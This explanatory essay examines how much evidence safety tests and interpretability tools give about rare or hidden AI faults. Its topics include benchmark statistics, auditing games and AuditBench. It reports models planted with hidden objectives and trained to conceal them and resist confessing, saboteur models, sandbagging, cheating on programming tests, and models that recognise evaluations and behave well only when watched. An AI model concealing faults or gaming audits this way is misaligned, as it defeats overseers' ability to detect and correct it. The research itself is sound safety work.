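An ordinary benchmark is quite informative about common failures, so Kaur is right that such tests aren't worthless. But a clean result on the same benchmark is hardly any evidence that rare failures are absent.

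Kaur also calculates how rare failures must be before testing stops being useful. Even a clean result on 100,000 prompts can't halve the odds that a model is unsafe if an unsafe model would fail less than about 1.4 times in 100,000. This boundary assumes that an acceptable model fails half as often as an unsafe one, that the prompts are independent, that the scoring rule is fixed, and that developers can run at most 100,000 prompts. Halving the odds is a lenient standard, and requiring a tenfold reduction would raise the boundary to about 4.6 in 100,000. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, falls below the boundary, because nobody has good estimates of those failure rates.

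The paper is a preprint from the research group of a security company, APIsec, but these calculations are correct. One of its prominent claims is misleading, though. Kaur writes that 520 clean prompts provide 1.4 times as much evidence as a single harmful output when the failure rate is 1 in 100. The ratio is correct, but both results are evidence that the model is acceptable. In 520 prompts, an unsafe model would have produced about five harmful outputs and an acceptable one two or three, so seeing only one is also reassuring.

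Prompts in real benchmarks are not fully independent. Benchmark writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. If the prompts came in groups of 25 with a modest correlation of 0.1, then by Kaur's rough adjustment 520 of them would count as about 150, and the ratio would rise from 0.77 to about 0.93. A clean result also limits the failure rate only on prompts like those in the test, so a benchmark can't reveal misbehavior that occurs only on inputs it leaves out, however many prompts it contains.

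### What engineers concluded about aircraft software

Aviation engineers faced the same limits decades ago. Critical systems in civil aircraft must cause fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* why this requirement is reasonable. At exactly that rate, a single critical system would still have about a 10% chance of causing at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

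Nobody can test software long enough to confirm that it has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA's Langley Research Center consider a system with that chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. On average it would run for 10 billion hours before failing, so engineers testing one copy would expect to wait more than a million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still expect to wait 114 years.

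Butler and Finelli also examined two shortcuts. In one, engineers fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. But testing tends to expose the frequent faults first, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it improves the program less. Butler and Finelli extended the trend for six real programs to the required level of reliability and estimated that finding just the last fault that had to be fixed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

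The other shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the majority output. If three versions each failed once in a million runs, and failed independently, two would fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But people make similar mistakes on difficult problems. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independent versions would produce. Butler and Finelli point out that engineers can't establish independence at very low failure rates without the testing they hoped to avoid.

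Littlewood and Strigini put the problem in Bayesian terms. Suppose an observer starts with no view about a program's failure rate and watches it run for t0 hours without a failure. On their assumptions, the probability that it runs for a further t hours is

t0 / (t0 + t)

If an observer starts with no strong belief about a program's reliability, a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000, but only about one chance in a thousand of running for another million. An observer who gives it an even chance of lasting a million hours must have thought that almost as likely before the test. In one worked case, 1,000 hours without failure raise that probability only from 46% to 50%.

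A different starting belief can make the same test more useful. Someone who is sure that a program is either perfect or fails about once every 200 hours will learn a lot from 1,000 clean hours, because the faulty program would have less than a 1% chance of running that long without failing. But they would need good grounds for ruling out the failure rates in between.

The engineers Littlewood and Strigini criticized the aviation guidelines of the time, which conceded that nobody could demonstrate the required failure rate and relied on good development practice instead. They also considered a development method's past success weak evidence. For someone who knows nothing else about the method, ten successes in ten projects give only a 92% chance that the next project will succeed. Several kinds of evidence together would justify more confidence, but not nearly enough to show that a system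 meets the required failure rate.

The preferred approach was to require less of the software. Engineers could keep designs simple, separate the safety functions from everything else, and add independent protection so that no single program had to be almost perfect. Guidelines for the British nuclear industry took this approach and did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands.

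Butler and Finelli saw two options. Engineers could lower the requirement to a level they could test, or give up on measuring reliability by experiment. A NASA page that Butler curated argues for building life-critical systems with formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check a design against its specification. Johnson and Butler add in *Design for Validation* that this is practical only if engineers design the system with proof in mind. Littlewood and Strigini also valued proofs but put less weight on them, because a proof can contain errors and covers only a formal description of the system, not the real system. The second objection would be even stronger for AI, because nobody has a formal description of "honest" behaviour.

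Faster computers have since made far more simulated testing possible. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, wrote that the main doubt then is whether engineers can trust the simulator and the program that decides which answers are correct. They added that their earlier work had not set a universal limit on what testing can show, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence available. They still thought some requirements were well beyond what testing could show.

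If nobody can measure a failure rate below one in a million, every safety technique lacks that measurement. Its absence is a reason to doubt any claim of that level of safety, but not a reason to single out interpretability.

### A clean reading from an interpretability tool

Enough trials will eventually reveal a rare failure, but they might never reveal a hidden fault, because the tests may not cover the situations where it appears or the model may be concealing it. This is one reason to look inside the model, although finding nothing with an interpretability tool doesn't show that there is no fault either.

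Suppose a tool catches half of all bad models and never flags a good one. A clean result is then half as likely from a bad model as from a good one, which is a likelihood ratio of 0.5. If there was a 20% chance that the model was bad before the test, a clean result lowers it to about 11%. That is a useful reduction, but probably not enough to justify relying on the model with anything dangerous. Running the tool again would add nothing if it misses the same models every time.

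If this tool did flag the model, the model would certainly be bad, because the tool never flags good ones. In practice, researchers would have to establish both the tool's false alarm rate and its detection rate. If it had cleared 30 good models without a false alarm, its false alarm rate could still be as high as 10%, by the rule of three. If it had caught 10 of 20 bad models, its true detection rate could plausibly be between 27% and 73%, and a clean result would lower a 20% suspicion that a model is bad to between 6% and 15%. These estimates also assume that the models in the trial had faults like the ones researchers fear.

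Neel Nanda, one of Smith's co-authors at Google DeepMind, argued in 2025 that current interpretability tools can't rule out deception and that future ones probably won't be able to either. He used to believe the opposite because, like Karnofsky, he expected that a deceptive AI would find it much harder to fake its internals than its behaviour. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had recently made a similar argument that interpretability could lead to reliable safeguards. Nanda now thinks that people who argue this way hold behavioural tests to a standard that interpretability can't meet either.

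Nanda's main difficulty is with proving a negative. Networks store many concepts in overlapping patterns, and tools such as sparse autoencoders lose some information when they separate them. If researchers find no deception in the parts they understand, it could still be in the rest, and nobody knows whether understanding 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model would be enough. One answer is to run only the part researchers understand and discard the rest. Nanda doesn't think this solves the problem, at least given what researchers currently count as understanding, because a feature may not mean quite what its label suggests, and its exact values could carry information nobody has noticed. He might accept the idea under a stricter definition of understanding, but his main concern is whether researchers could meet it.

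Nanda, though, suggests that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe, which is a very high standard. For a clean result to lower the estimated chance that a model is bad from 20% to 0.1%, a tool with no false alarms would need to catch about 99.6% of bad models. By the rule of three, researchers could support that claim by running the tool on about 750 bad models without missing one. They don't have 750 models that they can confidently label as deceptive in the relevant way, so they couldn't show that such a tool was good enough even if they had one now.

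The weaker tool can still be useful, and Nanda wants developers to combine interpretability with behavioural tests in the hope that each will catch some of what the other misses. If two tools each caught half of bad models and their misses were independent, two clean results would cut the odds that a model is bad to a quarter of what they were. But Knight and Leveson's programs are a reason not to assume independence, and a model that is good at hiding from one tool may also be good at hiding from the other. Nanda is less certain about the long run, because future AI systems might do enough research to change what interpretability can achieve.

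### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness makes behavioural tests less informative because bad models that recognise a test can pass it by behaving well. Suppose a set of test scenarios catches 90% of bad models that don't realise they are being tested, and never flags a good one. If no models recognise the test, a bad model is a tenth as likely to pass as a good one, so a pass lowers a 20% probability that a model is bad to about 2%.

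Suppose half of bad models recognise the test and behave well during it. A bad model then passes with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.55, and a pass lowers the probability that the model is bad only to 12%. If 90% of bad models recognise the test, a bad model passes with probability 0.91, and a pass lowers the probability that the model is bad only to 19%. If they all recognise it, a bad model is as likely to pass as a good one, so a pass is no evidence about whether the model is bad.

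Adding more scenarios of the same kind doesn't solve this. They might eventually catch every bad model that fails to recognise the test, but the half that recognise it would keep passing, so the ratio could never fall below 0.5. The rule of three would give an ever smaller upper bound on the failure rate as scenarios were added. That bound would be correct for how models behave in tests, but it wouldn't apply when a model thinks nobody is watching.

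NPR's *How evaluators test if an AI model is safe* quotes a statement by OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models in situations where the models believe nobody is watching or controlling them. He is well placed to notice this, but his statement doesn't include a measured rate.

Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much from evaluations beyond the specific settings tested. He still thinks there is "pretty strong evidence" that current systems don't game their tasks to serve very long-term goals. These views are compatible because evidence for the second needn't come from clean test results. Researchers do catch models gaming their tasks, and they can study what goals the gaming seems to serve.

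### Better tests instead of bigger ones

Developers can often learn more by improving a test than by enlarging it. Kaur gives the example of a red-team campaign that provokes harmful behaviour in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. A clean result from this campaign is one-ninth as likely for an unsafe model as for an acceptable one (0.1/0.9, or 0.11). If unsafe models fail once in 1,000 prompts and acceptable ones half as often, a benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide equally strong evidence.

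A clean result is evidence that a model is acceptable only if the test campaign provokes harm more often in unacceptable models than in acceptable ones. If it provoked harm in 90% of both, a clean result would have a likelihood ratio of 1 and would not help tell them apart. Kaur therefore criticises the common practice of reporting only how often an attack works. When an expert sends a hundred prompts and adjusts each one in light of the last response, testers have to count them as one campaign because the prompts aren't independent trials.

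The 90% and 10% are illustrative, and Kaur has not shown that any existing campaign achieves them. The same reasoning applies to hidden faults and can help researchers choose which tests to build. Nanda proposes several that don't require access to a model's activations. Researchers could edit a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, so that the model appears to have concluded it isn't being tested. They could also question many copies of the model separately and look for inconsistencies, or give it tempting opportunities to misbehave. An honest model should behave much as before in all of these tests, but a deceptive one might not. Interpretability can also help if researchers can find and suppress a model's internal signs of evaluation awareness during the test, as Anthropic tried to do when it audited Claude Sonnet 4.5.

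Outside evaluators seldom get enough time for good tests. NPR reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do in biology, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra before the model's release. A voluntary standard for evaluators says that at least 20 business days are often necessary. A clean result from a hurried evaluation should reassure people less than one from a longer evaluation by equally skilled evaluators.

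Evaluators also have to estimate how often their test catches bad models. To do that, they need a positive control, which is a model they know has the fault. Kaur writes that AI laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests catch them. The false alarm rate is harder to measure, because researchers need models they know are acceptable. If the model under test recognises tests better than the positive control did, the measured detection rate will be too high.

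## Controlled tests of interpretability

Researchers can also test interpretability with positive controls. They plant a fault in a model, keep it secret from auditors, and see whether the auditors find it. Since 2025, several groups have used planted faults to measure how much interpretability tools help. Others have compared the tools with simpler methods and with chance.

### Auditing games

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic had four teams of auditors look for a hidden objective in a language model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes this design, called an auditing game. A red team trained the model to exploit known biases in a reward model, which scores a model's answers during training. The team also trained the model not to reveal this objective. The auditors, who didn't know the objective, could use behavioural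 tests, interpretability tools and analysis of the training data, though not every team had the same access.

Three of the four teams found the objective. Their success depended heavily on samples of the training data, which the fourth team did not have.

The game showed that auditors with good access can find an objective that a model has been trained to conceal. It is much weaker evidence about which kind of access mattered. If access to the data made no difference and one team was going to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team without the data. The game also can't show how much interpretability contributed, because the auditors had other methods that might have been enough.

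Human auditors can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic replaced them with AI agents, which can start afresh any number of times. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that an agent with chat, interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data found the hidden objective from Marks's study in 13% of attempts. The agents tended to fixate on their early ideas. When Bricken's team ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

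Bricken's team compared agents with different tools to estimate what each tool added. They found that the interpretability tools and the data search were key to winning. In one run, an agent used an interpretability tool to guess that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed the guess by testing the model. The comparison is better evidence for interpretability than the human game, but it comes mostly from a single model. The team also developed the agents on that model, so they may do worse on others.

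Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested Anthropic's own auditing process on three models they had trained to sabotage the company and two benign models, which they included to check for false alarms. A person working with an automated agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither benign model. Five models are too few to estimate the process's accuracy precisely. A process that caught just 37% of such saboteurs would still catch all three about 5% of the time, and one that wrongly flagged 78% of benign models would still clear both about 5% of the time. The saboteurs also weren't trained to hide what they were doing, so the result is evidence only about overt sabotage.

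### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) ran a much larger version of the experiment, planting 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in almost any conversation. Others appear only in particular circumstances. For example, a model might subtly favour Russia's interests when discussing policy, or give only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic.

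The team planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour, and others on 40,000 invented documents that described the model as having it. Many of the resulting models confessed when asked, which would have made the audit too easy, so the team trained them again to resist confessing. A milder method showed the model examples of good concealment, and a stronger one also penalised confessions. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two kinds of concealment training produced 56 models.

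The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the model it was investigating, and in most runs it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (word fragments), it had to name up to ten behaviours that the model might have, and it succeeded if any of them matched the planted behaviour. The team ran the agent 16 times on each model with each tool, for a total of 896 runs per tool. Allowing ten guesses makes success easier, so the comparison between tools is more informative than any single tool's success rate.

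The extra tools were of two kinds. Black-box tools use only a model's inputs and outputs. In prefilling, for example, the agent writes the first words of the model's answer and lets the model continue. In user persona sampling, the agent has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. In text completion, the agent gives the model raw text to continue, outside any conversation. Petri, another black-box tool, automatically holds many probing conversations with the model and passes on the most worrying ones.

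White-box tools also use the model's internals. The team tested sparse autoencoders, two forms of steering, and the logit lens, which decodes the model's intermediate predictions of the next word. They also tested activation oracles, language models trained to describe another model's activations in plain English.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate over all 56 models |
|---|---|
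| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| User persona sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any one of those three, without a helper model | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the three best configurations, a second language model wrote a varied set of prompts, ran them all through the tool and gave the agent the results. The same tools did not help when the agent had to write the prompts itself.

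Over the whole benchmark, white-box tools made little difference to the success rate, because gains on some models nearly cancelled losses on others. On models trained on documents with the milder concealment training, the tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, averaged over the five tools. On models trained on conversations with the same concealment training, they made almost no difference. With the stronger concealment training, they lowered the rate by 3.5 percentage points on document-trained models and 3.8 points on conversation-trained ones.

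White-box tools would have looked useful in a test of only the first group and like a hindrance in a test of only the last. Nobody knows which group, if any, most resembles a future model with a fault that nobody planted. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore recommend testing auditing tools on models trained in many different ways. Their results are also a reason to be careful with the earlier finding that interpretability tools were key to winning Marks's game, which came from one model.

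Black-box tools were also unreliable. The three best had most of their advantage on document-trained models, where text completion with a helper succeeded in more than 80% of runs, perhaps because a model trained on documents about its own behaviour tends to reproduce them when asked to continue a text. On conversation-trained models with the stronger concealment training, no tool of either kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the twelve did worse. The average success rate on those models was 22.2%.

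The averages also hide some large effects. One planted behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation, which appeared only when the model discussed specific legislation. On one model with this behaviour, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which picked out features related to regulation and led the agent to ask about AI policy. If the tool had made no difference, there would have been about a 1 in 130 chance of a gap that large in its favour. But the team chose this model as an illustration from 56 on which such a gap could have appeared. The transcripts make the effect more convincing, because they show the agent following up on the features. Even so, activation oracles led to 14 successes on the same model, and prefilling with a helper led to 15.

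None of the white-box tools helped find the special treatment of Anthropic researchers. User persona sampling with a helper revealed it in 15 of 16 runs on one model, because the model invented users who worked at Anthropic when it wrote the user's messages.

The comparison between black-box and white-box tools wasn't quite even. The sparse autoencoder, logit lens and activation oracle all read the model's activations on the same 50 generic prompts, while the helper models wrote new prompts and could take hints from the agent. A white-box tool with its own helper might have done better. All the planted behaviours came from narrow training on one base model. Sheshadri and colleagues note that such training changes a small and readable part of a model, so the faults it creates may be easier to find than natural ones. In a 2025 study they cite, Minder and colleagues gave an AI agent a comparison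 of a model's activations before and after such training, and it identified the subject of the training much more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model.

In an auditing game run by Taylor and colleagues (2025), however, auditors with only black-box access could not identify the models that deliberately underperformed on tests of ability.

### A useless tool or an unskilled user

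Some AuditBench tools produced good evidence about the planted behaviour when the team examined their output directly, but did not help the agent find the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and found several causes.

Agents often didn't use their tools or used them badly. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion without a helper, the agent never called it. Agents with prefilling often made the model begin with words it would probably have said anyway, which defeats the purpose of prefilling.

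Some tools also distracted the agents. Agents that read Petri's summaries asked the model about a third as many questions of their own as agents with only chat. Half of these agents used those questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as whether the model wanted to preserve itself, and missed behaviours they would normally have found. The steering tool meant to make models more honest often made them admit to faults they didn't have, which the agents then investigated.

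The agents didn't always reach the right conclusion, even with good evidence. One planted behaviour was to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is a strong hint. The agents responded with generic questions about puzzles and code, and didn't check for cheating.

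The success of a tool is therefore roughly a product of three probabilities:

P(success) = P(tool shows relevant evidence) × P(agent looks at it) × P(agent draws the right conclusion)

Suppose a tool shows relevant evidence on 80% of models, but the agent looks at the evidence only half the time, and interprets it correctly in half of those cases. The tool will lead to a discovery on 20% of models. A much worse tool that shows evidence on only 20% of models would do equally well with an agent that always looked at the evidence and interpreted it correctly. Researchers who measure only the final success rate can't tell these tools apart.

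A null result is weaker evidence against a tool when the user may lack the skill to benefit from it. In the earlier example, a null result from a test with 80% power lowered confidence in a technique from 50% to 17%. But the test has 80% power only if the user is competent. If there is a 50% chance that the user is too unskilled to benefit from any tool, the power falls to about 43%, and a null result should lower confidence only to 38%.

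AuditBench contains an example of a null result that was due to the user. Text completion alone succeeded almost exactly as often as ordinary chat, and a researcher who stopped there would have dismissed it. With a helper model writing the prompts, text completion became the best tool in the benchmark. This is some reason to hope that white-box tools could improve in the same way. However, the team had already put a lot of work into filtering the output of the sparse autoencoder and the activation oracle, and the sparse autoencoder still gave little benefit on any type of model. It becomes less plausible that a tool's failures are only the user's fault as people put more effort into making it usable.

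Researchers can separate the two explanations by testing the tool and the user separately. They can have a judge who knows the planted behaviour check whether the tool's output contains relevant evidence. If it does, the tool works and the user needs help, but a better user can't make up for missing evidence. Researchers can also repeat the experiment with a more capable agent, since Claude Haiku 4.5 was not the strongest available and the gap may narrow as agents improve.

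Why a tool failed hardly matters, though, to a company that has to audit a model next week, because a tool its auditors can't use won't help them, even if better auditors could use it. The reason does matter to people deciding whether to keep developing the tool.

### Sparse autoencoders and simpler methods

An interpretability tool can work and still add nothing if a simpler method works as well. Much of the field focused on sparse autoencoders, but until 2025 researchers had seldom compared them with simpler methods. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), by Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues, lists some earlier successes, in which researchers used sparse autoencoders to remove bias from a classifier or to find misaligned features in a model of human preferences. Each of these studies examined a single example in detail, and they varied in how rigorously they compared sparse autoencoders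 with other methods.

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a negative result about sparse autoencoders. (Two members of the team, Lewis Smith and Neel Nanda, also wrote the paper on deception detectors discussed earlier.) They reasoned that if sparse autoencoders would eventually help with ambitious goals such as detecting deception, the autoencoders should already make possible something that was hard without them. So the team looked for a task that other people cared about, that had an objective score, and where they expected sparse autoencoders to have an advantage.

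The team chose the task of detecting harmful intent in users' requests to a chatbot. A request to build a weapon counts as harmful even if the user disguises it with a jailbreak, which is a prompt designed to get past a model's safeguards. Asking the chatbot to count the words in that request is considered harmless. The team trained detectors on about 4,000 examples, then tested them on 3,850 others from different datasets and with different jailbreaks to see which had learned to recognise harmful intent and which had only learned peculiarities of the training examples.

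The baseline was a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of all the model's activations at one point in the network and flags the request if the sum is high enough. The alternative probe could use only a few features from a sparse autoencoder. The team had expected this restriction to help, because a probe limited to a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to pick up on spurious patterns in the training data.

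The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A probe using a single sparse autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training examples. A probe using about 20 features fitted them and did well on similar examples, but did distinctly worse on the new ones. The team suspected that their sparse autoencoders had seen too little chat data, but training them further on conversations closed only about half of the gap. A linear probe trained on the sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations also did significantly worse on new examples, which suggests that the sparse autoencoder was discarding some relevant information.

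The comparison was slightly unfair to sparse autoencoders. The team had used them to discover that harmful and harmless examples were formatted differently, for instance in whether they ended with a bracket, and had cleaned up the data before testing the linear probe. Without that cleanup, the probe might have relied on the brackets. The team thought they could probably have found the problem by other means with more time.

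Kantamneni and colleagues also compared sparse autoencoder probes with simple baselines on many datasets and in several difficult conditions. The probes did better on some datasets, but in every condition they did worse on average than logistic regression, a standard statistical method.

Occasional wins are weak evidence, because with enough datasets the worse method will win on some by luck. But a method that is worse on average can still be worth having if it succeeds where others fail. To test this, the team compared detectors that could use both sparse autoencoders and the baselines with detectors that could use only the baselines. Adding sparse autoencoders did not consistently improve performance. The team also tried uses where sparse autoencoders had looked promising, such as finding misleading patterns in a dataset, and got similar results with simpler methods.

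These null results are more convincing than most. Both teams chose tasks where they expected sparse autoencoders to do well, used strong baselines, and would have welcomed a success, since DeepMind's team had invested heavily in the technique. They are therefore less likely to have missed a benefit through lack of effort. But the studies are not independent, because Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on both. Both studies also tested probes, so a flaw in using sparse autoencoders for probing would affect both.

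Probing may also have been an unfair test of sparse autoencoders, because they should be most useful when nobody knows what to look for. If researchers already know what they are looking for and have thousands of labelled examples, they can train a detector directly, and it would be surprising if an unsupervised tool did better. DeepMind's team accepted part of this point. They became less confident in their argument that a few meaningful features should generalise better, but still expected sparse autoencoders to be useful for investigating mysterious behaviour in models.

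AuditBench tests that use, and sparse autoencoders did poorly there too, though they occasionally succeeded. Both sets of results would be harder to explain away than either alone, since the tasks have little in common.

DeepMind's team said that no single negative result should change anyone's mind much, because nobody knew yet which tasks suited sparse autoencoders best. The lack of positive results worried them more. Other groups had reported failures at steering models and making them forget information, and most successes measured against a clear baseline were in rather contrived settings. They argued that if sparse autoencoders were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find a task where they beat other methods. The team lowered the priority of fundamental research on sparse autoencoders, and that decision became part of a wider dispute about funding interpretability.

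*Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, by the Kantamneni team, takes a similar view. It says it is reasonable to keep working on a more ambitious version of sparse autoencoders, as long as people don't confuse that with believing the current ones are great.

One interpretability method failed in this experiment, but another, the linear probe, was nearly perfect at a task that looks difficult. DeepMind's team concluded that linear probes could monitor models for unsafe behaviour with little compute. People sometimes cite these results as evidence against interpretability as a whole, which is a mistake because linear probes are interpretability tools too.

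### Sparse autoencoders and chance

Another way to check a tool is to compare it with a version that can't have learned much. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison because researchers had treated high scores on four standard measures as evidence that sparse autoencoders find a model's real features.

The encoder of a sparse autoencoder determines which features are active. The decoder assigns each feature a direction in the space of activations and adds the directions together to reconstruct the original activation. Normally both parts learn during training. Korznikov's team made one version that kept the feature directions fixed at random values and another that kept the encoder fixed at random values. In a third version, which they call soft-frozen, the directions started at random values and could move only a limited distance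 from them.

They trained all of these on activations from Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. If the standard measures reward finding real features, ordinary sparse autoencoders should do much better than the restricted ones.

| Measure | Ordinary sparse autoencoder | Soft-frozen version |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability of the features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
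| Detecting a concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

To measure interpretability, the team drew 200 features at random. One language model wrote a description of each feature, and another used the description to predict which passages of text would activate it. The score is the proportion of correct predictions, so guessing would score 0.5. The features of the restricted versions often looked meaningful to people too, such as one that responded to phrases about future events and deadlines.

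The soft-frozen version is less random than it sounds, because its directions can still learn quite a lot and its encoder is free to learn as usual. Each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value, so it can turn by up to 37 degrees. Two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional space are almost always nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine similarity of about 0.02. By turning 37 degrees, a direction can raise its similarity to any perpendicular target to 0.6.

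The versions with fully random parts are a stricter comparison, and most of them did worse. They scored about 0.6 on reconstruction, compared with 0.85 for the ordinary version, and between 0.57 and 0.63 on editing facts. On detecting a concept from one feature, however, the version with random directions matched the ordinary one at 0.70 in one setting. The team explains that a dictionary with over 70,000 features will contain some that match almost any concept by luck. The concept detection measure is therefore almost no evidence that a sparse autoencoder has found real features, while the reconstruction and editing measures can at least distinguish a trained tool from a fully random one.

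Suppose someone is initially 50% confident that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find real features. They expect a high interpretability score with 90% probability if SAEs do and 10% if they don't, so a high score should raise their confidence to 90%. If they then learn that a tool with nearly random features would get a high score 80% of the time, the likelihood ratio falls from 9 to about 1.1, and their confidence should fall to 53%. It shouldn't fall below the initial 50%, because the discovery only removes a reason to believe in the tool. Korznikov's team likewise describe their results as a critique of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

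An experiment with artificial data provides some direct evidence against sparse autoencoders. Researchers combined 3,200 invented features into artificial activations and checked whether four types of sparse autoencoder could recover the features. In the more realistic version, where some features were much more common than others, all four types accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them the most common ones, while the fourth recovered 43%. A tool that finds mainly common features is a bad choice for detecting rare misbehaviour. But the artificial features were independent of each other, unlike those in a real model. The problem may also lie partly in particular designs, since the fourth type recovered 99.9% of the features in a simpler version of the experiment.

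In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) found a different weakness in a common interpretability measure. In this version of the measure, a language model sees a short passage with some words marked and judges whether the marked words fit the description of a feature. On Neuronpedia, a public website that stores such tests, most passages that activate a feature are cut so that the strongest activation falls on the middle token. A rule that answers yes whenever the middle token is marked, without using the description, scored 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the description. Chen had to reconstruct which tokens were marked, but a rule that only counts the marks, which depends less on the reconstruction, scored 0.969.

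A high score on such a test doesn't necessarily mean that the description is good. But Chen also found little sign that the language models were using the shortcut, and they rarely followed it in the few cases where it gave the wrong answer. Chen then cut passages at random places to remove the position clue. One scoring model's predictions had a correlation of 0.33 with the feature's real activity when it was given the right description, and 0.01 when it was given another feature's description. The descriptions therefore do contain information, though the usual scores overstate the evidence for this.

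Experiments with planted answers mostly avoid these problems. AuditBench gives a tool credit for features that look meaningful only if they help the agent name the right behaviour.

### Testing against a randomised network

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a general version of the comparison with chance. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. They had tested a huge number of locations without correcting for the false positives this produces. Interpretability methods have failed in similar ways, with researchers finding apparently meaningful features, and even apparent algorithms, in untrained networks with random weights.

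The proposed test works like this. Researchers apply their method to the trained network and record how well the resulting explanation fits. They then make B copies of the network, replace the weights in each with random ones, apply the same method to every copy, and record those scores as well. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high as the trained network) / (B + 1)

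With 100 random copies, the result is significant at the usual 5% level only if at most four of them match the trained network. Reaching that level takes at least 20 copies, because the smallest possible p-value with 20 is 1/21, just under 5%.

The paper applies the test to probes. Researchers often train a probe on each layer of a network, find that it predicts some property better than guessing, and conclude that the network represents that property. With BERT, an older language model, probes on every layer could tell positive film reviews from negative ones far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the same layers with random weights. Probes for parts of speech beat those on the random networks only in the middle layers.

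A probe can detect sentiment in a random network because the network scrambles its input without destroying it. The words of a review are still there in some form, so the probe can learn that "dreadful" goes with negative reviews even if the network has learned nothing about sentiment. Comparing the probe's accuracy with guessing therefore can't separate what the network has computed from what was already in the words.

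Some findings hold up under the test. Another experiment used probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Much of the geographical information was already in the model's representations of individual words, before any further processing. But in the last layers, probes predicted location clearly better from the trained model than from copies whose later layers had random weights, so the trained model had learned some geography beyond what was in those word representations.

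Whether a tool needs to pass this test depends on what people want it for. A probe that works equally well on a random network doesn't support the claim that a model has an internal representation of deception. But if a company only wants to flag harmful requests, it doesn't matter much whether the probe relies on the model's understanding or on the words of the request, as long as it catches the harmful ones. The company should then compare the probe with a simple text classifier, which might do the same job without access to the model's internals. A probe that relies on the words could also fail when a model deceives people in ordinary language.

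Beating a random network is a fairly weak test, as the paper acknowledges, and an explanation can pass it and still be wrong. For example, a network might copy its input to two components, A and B, and switch its output on if either is on. A researcher who disables B would see that the network still works and conclude that A is the mechanism, while one who disables A would conclude that it is B. Both explanations would fit the observations perfectly and beat a random network, but each leaves out one of the components.

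In this small example, researchers could rule out the explanation with only B by switching A on while the input is off, because the output would still come on. The same experiment on B would rule out the explanation with only A. Large networks have many such backup routes, and some operate only in certain contexts, so researchers don't usually know in advance which experiment would distinguish the explanations. This matters for safety because disabling one route to a dangerous behaviour may leave another intact.

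## Experiments on oversight with human and model judges

Scalable oversight methods are meant for questions whose answers the supervisor can't check. To test these methods, researchers still need to know the right answers, so they choose questions that someone other than the supervisor can mark. This gives them the same advantage as researchers who plant a fault in a model and know what its auditors should find. The supervisor might be a layperson given a question about contract law, someone who hasn't read the story a question is about, or a weak AI model grading a stronger one.

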